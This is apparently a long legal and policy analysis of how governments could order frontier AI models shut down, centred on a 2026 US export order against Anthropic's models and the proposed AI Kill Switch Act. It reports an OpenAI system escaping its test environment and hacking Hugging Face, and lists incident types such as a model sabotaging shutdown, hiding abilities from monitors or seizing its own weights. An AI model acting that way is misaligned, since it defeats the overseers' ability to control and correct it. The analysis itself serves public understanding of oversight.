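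The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had any warning. Fortune's source said the company had received no earlier communication of a national security threat, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account that Anthropic refused a request. Both could be partly true if officials asked for the model's removal without describing the problem as a national security threat. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Some observers suspected retaliation, since Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over measures that a judge called "illegal and baseless" (WNYC, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

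### How the government lifted the order

Lutnick relaxed the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reported that about 100 organizations regained access. The order had affected the National Security Agency, among other users.

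Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed restricted, so for a few days the public could not use it even though selected organizations could use the version with fewer. That makes sense if the government worried mostly about who had the model, because it could vet a hundred organizations but not hundreds of millions of people.

On June 30, Lutnick removed the license requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

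Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to any model that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry. The company had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

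The Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to the June 30 letter as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, objects that the letter includes no criteria for reimposing them and no right to a hearing or an appeal. Kessler told the House that other developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary testing program in the president's executive order of June 2.

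### The legal basis, step by step

The underlying statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows the Commerce Department to require licenses for civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Act covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS implements it through the Export Administration Regulations.

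Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Act, permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

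Under a rule like this, BIS notifies a company by sending an "is informed" letter. The department would normally publish a proposal and take comments before changing export rules for a whole industry, but an "is informed" letter binds one company immediately, and the government usually keeps it confidential. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Kessler, the letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which do review license applications. Earlier letters usually concerned particular foreign buyers, however, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

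The order could apply to people inside the United States because of the deemed export rule. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology to a French engineer in its office, the law treats that as an export to France. The rule fits Anthropic's staff fairly well, because a French researcher who opened the files containing Mythos 5's weights would receive the technology itself. It is much less clear that a French student in Boston receives any technology by asking Fable 5 a question.

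The order has weak points. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence users in listed countries, but Lutnick restricted a much wider group, including Canadian lawyers and Japanese programmers. The regulations also define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify such an item. A Biden administration rule would have explicitly added model weights to the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

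Procedure is another difficulty. On June 18, four House members, including Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, sent Lutnick a dozen questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the Export Control Reform Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology, and if not, what authority allowed it to skip those steps.

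### Whether using a model remotely is an export

When someone in Montreal asks Fable 5 a question, the weights never leave the server. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

| What the order controls | Whom it affects | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who handle the files, and anyone abroad who receives them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
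| Dangerous answers | Foreigners who could obtain them | Lutnick restricted whole models, whatever the answer |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service |

Only control over use clearly supports what the government demanded, and BIS's past positions count against that control. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if the foreigners did not receive the underlying technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, under a 2016 BIS rule, merely having potential access to technology is not a "release" of it, because potential access doesn't reveal anything.

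The government's best response may be to point to distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers copy its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce part of the technology, selling access to a model resembles exporting the technology in small pieces.

Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, even though an expert can, with difficulty, work backward from it to something like the source. Distillation also takes a great many questions, so it would justify limits on suspicious heavy users much more easily than a ban on a Canadian lawyer who asks three questions a day.

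The theory about dangerous answers avoids part of this problem, since the answer does reach the user. If Fable 5 wrote code that someone needed to build a controlled hacking tool, that code could itself be controlled technology. But the theory would not cover harmless requests, such as one for a recipe. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep the dangerous answers from foreign users, so the argument again depends on the jailbreak.

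Members of Congress had already concluded that export controls did not cover remote access. On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to CM Trade Law (2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the Secretary determined that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

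The vote weakens the government's case but doesn't settle the matter, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has. The speakers in the House debate were also thinking mainly about Chinese companies renting advanced chips, not about people using chatbots. The Senate's version also targets rented computing power, though IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank's brief on the bill, argues that it defines the term too narrowly. After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate banking committee, where it was still pending when Latham & Watkins (2026) described it. BIS's own opinions are probably stronger evidence than the vote, because companies had relied on them for more than a decade.

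Sending model weights to a server in Stockholm is plainly an export, but anyone who sent Fable 5 there before the evening of June 12 did so before Lutnick imposed the license requirement. A rule about future exports would stop Amazon from sending more copies to Sweden, but it would not obviously require Amazon to switch off a copy already there, unless each foreigner's use of that copy was a new export. Even where the weights had left the country, the worldwide shutdown therefore depended on treating foreigners' use of the model as an export, which is the most doubtful part of the legal theory.

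### How far one letter reached

The government wrote to one company in San Francisco, and access stopped on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, including in Amazon's Stockholm region. It did not have to enter a data center or find out where the copies were. A European customer who had chosen servers in Europe would have lost Fable 5 too. The nationality of the companies mattered more than the location of the machines, since Anthropic and all three cloud hosts are American. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers drew the same conclusion and called Washington's power a "kill switch" that showed why the EU needed its own AI.

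The letter worked quickly because everyone cooperated, so the episode is weaker evidence of what the government could have forced them to do. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening, then negotiated instead of suing. If it had refused, the government could have sought penalties, but the models might have kept running while a court considered the case. Amazon, a host whose own researchers had found the jailbreak, was unlikely to resist. The Commerce Department could have sent a separate letter to an American host, but a foreign host with no business in the United States would have had much less to fear from one.

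Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its authority under the Act. Legion dropped the case once the models were available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on whether using a model remotely is an export.

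No host state is publicly known to have objected formally. Sweden, for example, could have argued that a server in Stockholm was subject to Swedish law and that Swedish businesses depended on it. If Sweden had ordered Amazon to keep Fable 5 running there, Amazon would have had to disobey either Sweden or the United States.

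## Other United States powers, and the bills that would add to them

The Commerce Department stretched an export rule in June because no federal law plainly lets an official order a model shut down. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that without such a law, Washington can regulate AI companies effectively only through "ad hoc legal contortions". Older statutes give presidents emergency powers over trade, production and communications, and courts can order companies to stop breaking the law. Congress wrote none of these statutes with AI models in mind, and none would reach every copy of a model.

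| Power | What it could stop | Copies abroad | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency economic powers | Service to foreigners; foreign models in the US market | Many of those that American companies run | Exemption for informational materials |
| Defense Production Act | Use of particular chips for a model | Few, if any | Congress designed it to increase production |
| Section 706, Communications Act | Network connections | None | Needs a proclamation of war or emergency |
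| Court injunction | Unlawful conduct by a company | Those the company controls | Someone must have a legal claim |
| Chip export licenses | Deliveries and support for chips | Indirect pressure on data centers | No direct power over the model |

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The government can then forbid dealings in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest.

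IEEPA would have suited part of what the Commerce Department wanted in June. Sanctions can restrict services as well as goods, so the government would not have to argue that a chatbot's answer is an export. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to the Harvard Law Review. A ban on serving foreigners could also apply to copies abroad, because sanctions normally bind American companies and their overseas branches. But they often don't bind subsidiaries incorporated in other countries, and an American cloud company may own its foreign data centers through one. IEEPA is also a poor basis for stopping a model completely, because it is hard to find a foreign interest in a sale by an American developer to an American customer.

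The Berman Amendment is a bigger obstacle. It forbids the president to use IEEPA to restrict trade in informational materials, such as books, films and news. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, made the same argument about Fable 5. The argument seems strong for output such as an essay or a news summary, but weaker for a working program that breaks into a bank.

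IEEPA applies more clearly to foreign models. A 2019 executive order based on it lets the government block information technology that comes from foreign adversaries. Officials might use that order to keep a Chinese company's chatbot out of the American market, but the model would keep running in China.

Experts disagree about the Act's value. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* lists it among the most promising powers. A Lawfare analysis dismisses it quickly, but addresses the narrower question of whether a president could force developers to submit models for vetting.

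### Production and communications

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950, lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other business, allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, and demand information from industry. President Biden used it to make developers of especially large models report on their training, cybersecurity and safety tests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023).

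The Defense Production Act's power to demand reports does not let the government stop a model. Its allocation power comes closer, because an official could order a cloud company to give the military the chips running a model. But the developer could restart the model on other chips, and a judge might not believe that the military needed the original ones. Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it.

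A president without a suitable statute could not rely on an emergency alone. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown* that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply the same principle to AI research. They also think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, but that limits on releasing a model or offering access to it through an API (the interface other software uses) would be a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens. American courts rarely allow such restrictions.

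Section 706 of the Communications Act comes closer than any other current law to letting the president shut down a network. The president can close or take over "any facility or station for wire communication" after proclaiming a state or threat of war, as Jessica Rosenworcel of the Federal Communications Commission explained in Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*. A disaster or other national emergency is enough to allow the same for radio, including mobile phone networks. Rosenworcel noted that nobody had directly applied the section to the internet, but a 2010 Senate committee concluded that it would let a president "shut a network down", according to the Office of Rep. Anna Eshoo's *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*.

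Fiber-optic cables connect data centers to the outside world, so the stricter wartime condition would probably apply to them. Another clause in the U.S. Code's *War powers of President* covers giving some communications priority during a war. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns that a president could abuse it to slow data centers. Even at its broadest, section 706 would cut users off from a model but leave the chips running, and it would not apply to networks in other countries.

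### Injunctions

A federal court can order a company to stop running a model, but only if someone sues. The plaintiff needs a legal claim, such as copyright infringement or negligence, and must usually show that money could not repair the harm. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order the same day. The government can also sue. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can ask a court to halt a business practice it believes is unfair or deceptive. The Institute for Law & AI rates the commission's consumer protection powers as promising.

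An injunction works better than section 706 against copies held abroad, because it binds the company and its managers wherever the machines are. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch* (1952), the Supreme Court held that a federal court in Texas could act against an American who was putting the Bulova name on watches in Mexico City. The Court has since narrowed how far trademark law extends abroad, so an injunction's reach depends heavily on the law behind the claim. A plaintiff suing over harm to Americans would have a better chance of getting a worldwide order than one suing over harm in Sweden.

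Injunctions also bind anyone who knows about them and acts together with the defendant. A cloud host that kept a model running on the developer's behalf could therefore be in contempt of court. Amazon might have a defense for the copies it runs for its own customers, so a careful plaintiff would sue both the developer and Amazon.

### The June 2 order and the Pentagon's blacklist

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 did not create a power to stop a model. It asks developers to volunteer for tests of their models' hacking abilities, with access up to 30 days before wider release, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The Center for American Progress quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" under that part of the order. The clause did not remove officials' powers under other laws, and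 the Commerce Department used its export powers ten days after the order. The Center considers the administration's actions since April a licensing system in practice.

The Pentagon can designate a company a "supply chain risk", which shuts it out of defense business. It did this to Anthropic early in 2026, after the company refused to loosen contract terms against using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. No American company had received the designation before, according to the R Street Institute. Defense chief Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department, War on the Rocks reported. A developer might lose many customers this way, but the designation doesn't require anyone to shut a model down. Anthropic challenged the designation and asked a federal appeals court to suspend it, and the case was still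 under way in June.

### What chip licenses add

Export controls on chips give Washington some influence over foreign data centers whose owners and customers are not American. Companies from many countries need a Commerce Department license to receive Nvidia's most advanced chips. The controls still apply after delivery, so the owner may need permission to resell the chips or move them to another country. The department can attach conditions to a license, such as limits on who may use the chips, and can suspend or revoke it.

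If a company breaks a license condition, the export regulations also forbid anyone who knows about the violation to buy, finance, use or service the equipment involved. A data center in Malaysia could lose its repairs, its software support and perhaps its bank loans. The chips might keep running, because no American official can enter the building and a standard license gives the department no remote control over them. The threat works best on a company that still needs chips. G42 in Abu Dhabi, which plans to keep expanding its campus for years, would have more to lose than a host that had already bought everything it wanted.

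A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extends this influence to companies that only rent computing power. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. Because the license requirement applies to the chips, the department doesn't have to argue that remote use is an export, which was the weak point of its June letter. A Malaysian host might have to choose between a Chinese developer's business and its supply of chips. Copies on servers in China would be much harder to affect, especially if they ran on Chinese chips.

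### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) explicit power to order a shutdown. DHS would act through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would apply to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing U.S. cloud prices. Suppose an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour. Training a trillion-weight model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 83 million chip-hours and cost $167 million, so the bill would cover the model. If the price fell below $1.20 an hour, the bill would not cover the same model. DHS could correct for this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

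To be covered, a company must also operate the model or a system that incorporates it, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned, with its affiliates, at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means one particular model, a new release would be exempt at first because it would have no sales from the previous year. On that reading, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 in June 2026, since Anthropic had released it three days before the Commerce Department's letter. But DHS would probably read the phrase to include a company's earlier models.

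DHS would have to write rules on shutdown capability within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Companies would need to be able to stop inference, cut off all users or selected accounts, and shut the model down. DHS would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving an operation that depends on it to an earlier version.

DHS could issue an order only after deciding, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

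- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- the model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
- the model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

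The bill does not count events during structured testing, so it may not cover the incident that helped prompt it. In July, an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation, and that one of the models involved was unreleased. OpenAI could argue that the hack was part of a test, and that it was not yet offering the unreleased model to anyone. DHS could reply that the test ended when the system got out.

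Congressman Ted Lieu also presents the bill as an answer to the June dispute, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". But a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found through testing does not clearly fit any of the bill's four kinds of incident. DHS would have to argue that a model helping the wrong person was pursuing a goal Anthropic never intended. And the bill requires that an incident *has occurred*, so a warning that someone might use the model for a serious attack would not be enough.

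After an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and its operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The bill would therefore let the government pause a model but not delete it. DHS would then have to verify compliance and report to Congress.

The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. DHS would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. DHS could therefore reach a decision within a week, while the June restrictions lasted 18 days. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order and gives customers who lose access no appeal of their own.

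Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general requirements and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. At the higher rate, fines would equal the $500 million revenue threshold after 25 days. A large developer might be able to afford these fines for a while. DHS could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to order compliance.

### Cloud hosts and copies abroad

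The bill does not mention cloud hosts, but its definitions depend on who operates and sells a model, regardless of who trained it. Amazon runs copies of Claude on Bedrock and sells access to them, so the bill would cover Amazon if it earned enough from those sales. SpaceXAI provides Anthropic with computing power at Colossus 2. If SpaceXAI does not offer Claude to customers itself, DHS would have to direct an order about the copies there to Anthropic. Smaller hosts would fall below the revenue threshold, as would most people running a downloaded model.

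An order would bind "the covered entity at issue", so stopping a model everywhere could require one order to the developer and another to each large host. DHS would first need to know which company ran which copies.

It is less clear whether the bill covers copies held abroad. It sets no geographical limit on orders to stop inference, and an engineer in San Francisco could carry one out on servers in Ireland. But a court would start from the presumption that American statutes apply only within the United States. The clause on investigations mentions places "outside the United States", while the clause on orders does not. A company could argue that Congress left foreign copies out deliberately, and the government could answer that it was regulating a decision made at an American headquarters. Adding a sentence about copies abroad would settle the question in American courts.

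The definitions do not exclude foreign companies. If a Chinese developer had enough revenue to be covered, DHS could order it to stop a model it sells to Americans. If the developer refused, DHS could act only against the developer's assets and business partners within U.S. jurisdiction.

### Disputes over triggers and abuse

Frazier and Lisa Klaassen complain that kill switch proposals leave the triggers unclear, and this applies especially to the bill's fourth kind of incident. AI agents often do small things that nobody intended, and the bill sets no minimum amount of harm. A DHS secretary who wanted to punish a company could probably find an incident to cite. The sponsors' main safeguard is that an order must be proportionate to the incident, and companies can ask the D.C. Circuit to enforce that limit. Lieu argues that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to shut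 down rogue models.

DHS would still judge both the incident and the first appeal. Days before the June letter, according to Rozenshtein, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for government power to block dangerous models "in light of third-party assessment", with protections against political favoritism. H.R. 9917 requires consultation with two other senior officials but no assessment from outside the government. An independent panel would make abuse harder, but it might also delay an urgent order.

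Other critics think the switch itself would be dangerous. According to a commentary in CyberScoop, the bill would build "a point of failure" into technology that banks, power grids and water systems increasingly depend on. A hacker who gained control of the switch could cause the disruption the bill aims to prevent. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), by Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, opens with an imaginary AI that has changed its servers' passwords and locked out its human controllers, so a switch on those servers would be useless.

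The bill partly addresses the first objection by directing DHS to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure. It does not require the switch to be independent of the model's own servers, although DHS could add that in its rules. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will release them faster and win more customers. That may be true of customers who worry about rogue agents, but a hospital may worry more about losing its software in the middle of the day.

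### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill would therefore give the federal government no new power to order a shutdown, though it could make it easier for a company to comply with an order from an American court or a European regulator.

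On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes drug prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay. The objection only stopped the bill from passing by unanimous consent, though *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) described it as the end of the bill.

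Senate negotiators have also drafted a broader bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley has a separate safety bill. Senators expected none of these to move soon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). In the House in late June, Moran had already introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would make developers report safety incidents (Nextgov, 2026, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*).

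H.R. 9917 has made little visible progress. PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists it as in committee. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September, Congress had essentially lost its chance to act on AI before the November elections. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

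### California's proposals

California has considered a shutdown requirement for longer than Congress has. Four measures show how its position has changed.

| Measure | Must developers be able to shut a model down? | Who could order it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes | A court, if the attorney general sued | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | No | Nobody under this law | In force since January 2026 |
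| Executive Order N-9-26 | No, but it asks for advice on a requirement | Nobody under this order | Issued September 18, 2026 |
| November 18 recommendations | Yes, with verified procedures | The state, in an emergency | Needs legislation |

Under California's SB 1047, developers could not have begun training a covered model until they were able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training, the model, and all derivatives that the developer controlled. It did not cover versions that other people ran from downloaded weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

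SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, relies on disclosure. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California State Assembly. The attorney general can seek civil penalties. Officials might learn from a report that a model is dangerous, but SB 53 gives them no power to shut it down.

After the summer's rogue AI incidents, Newsom reconsidered a shutdown requirement. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* asked a state agency to study several changes to the law, including a requirement for a "kill switch" that an independent organization would test regularly. Two months later, the agency recommended giving the state "authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*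 (2026). It also recommended a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and a new governor will decide whether to turn the recommendations into law.

A California shutdown law could have effects far beyond the state, because no other American state has so much direct power over frontier developers. According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco. A state court can summon those companies' executives and hold them in contempt if they disobey its orders.

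The Constitution limits how California could use that power. States can regulate what companies sell to their residents, even when compliance changes how businesses operate elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs raised in cramped pens, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Similar reasoning would support an order to stop offering a dangerous model to Californians, but an order to stop serving Texans, or to switch off a copy in Stockholm, would be easier to challenge as an attempt to control business outside the state.

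California could answer that it was regulating decisions made in San Francisco. Courts in other U.S. states must generally honor a final judgment from a California court, but Swedish courts need not. Congress could also remove the state's power, and the Senate draft that Stan describes would override state AI laws.

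## What the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and other states could order

Anthropic, OpenAI and the largest cloud hosts have their headquarters in the United States, so most other governments cannot directly order their head offices to act. The European Union relies on controlling access to a large market. China can block foreign services and give orders to its own developers. A country such as Norway has power mainly over the data centers on its soil. Britain has broad emergency powers, but in late 2026 its Parliament was still debating whether ministers needed new ones for AI.

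### Withdrawal from the EU market

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, which can do many kinds of tasks. Article 88 gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, exclusive power to enforce these rules, which it does through its AI Office. A national regulator can therefore ask the Commission to act, but cannot itself order a model's withdrawal under these rules.

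Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", according to the Commission's *Article 93* page. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and offers it under its own name.

Despite the word "request", the Commission can fine a company that does not comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of $50 billion could therefore be fined up to $1.5 billion, the same amount that 75 days of noncompliance would cost under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the United States.

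The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Most foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the EU, whom the Commission can contact.

Article 93 is vague about when the Commission may have a model withdrawn. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely, harming, for example, public health or safety across the EU. The clause on withdrawal includes no such condition. But EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a developer could challenge a withdrawal if better safeguards would have been enough.

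The process would usually be much slower than the American one in June, when Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes. The Commission can demand documents, test the model and open a "structured dialogue" with the company. The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, although the Commission can shorten this in an emergency.

### Enforcement since August 2026

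The rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. An amendment to the Act that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for many high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit checks, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which took effect on August 2, 2026, as FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, confirms.

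Developers that placed a model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the rules for that model. These models include Claude Opus 4, which Google still listed in 2026. Before the 2027 deadline, the Commission would find it harder to justify withdrawing such a model for breaking the rules.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in reply to a journalist's question that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the exchange, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over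 specific incidents.

Two months later, in late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated them as the first test of the new powers. The Commission does not appear to have withdrawn any model.

The AI Office may struggle to act quickly. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office also depends heavily on what companies disclose. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

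The Commission could not have withdrawn the unreleased model involved in that incident, because nobody had put it on the market.

### Why the servers could keep running

The AI Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use "on the Union market", according to a note in Springlex's unofficial copy of the Act, *Article 93 Power to request measures*. The definition depends on where the developer supplies the model, not where the chips are.

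If the Commission withdrew a Claude model that runs in Amazon's Stockholm region, Anthropic would stop offering it to people and companies in the EU and ask Amazon to do the same. This would meet all the requirements of withdrawal without shutting down any chips. Servers in Stockholm and Virginia could still run the model for users in Canada, and Anthropic's engineers could keep using it in San Francisco.

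A recall might go a little further. The Act defines recalling an AI *system*, which is a product built on a model, as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use, but has no separate definition for models. If the same meaning applies to models, the Commission could ask a developer to disable a copy that a factory in Lyon runs on its own machines. The developer may have no technical way to do this, and Article 93 gives the Commission no power to order the factory to do it.

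The Commission's best argument for a wider order would rely on the clause on reducing risk. That clause requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks to the EU from a model's development and use, as well as from its sale. If an AI agent running in Texas were attacking French hospitals, the Commission could argue that pausing the agent was the only adequate way to reduce the risk. But that would extend a law about the European market to a computer in Texas, and no court has considered whether the law allows this.

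Sweden's government would be the obvious one to ask to stop the Stockholm servers for all users, because the AI Act leaves national security to the member states and Swedish police can enter the building. European courts can also order a company to stop infringing copyright, whatever the Commission decides.

### Italy's bans on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows European data protection regulators to impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing" of personal data, and they have already used this power against AI companies. They can fine a company that disobeys up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A chatbot can hardly operate without processing the personal data that people type into their questions, so a ban can have much the same effect as an order to withdraw the chatbot.

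Italy's regulator, the Garante, issued such an order to OpenAI on March 30, 2023. It objected that OpenAI had no apparent legal basis for collecting people's data to train its models, did not inform those people, and did not check users' ages. A software bug ten days earlier had also exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details to others. The order required OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy and gave it 20 days to explain how it would fix the problems.

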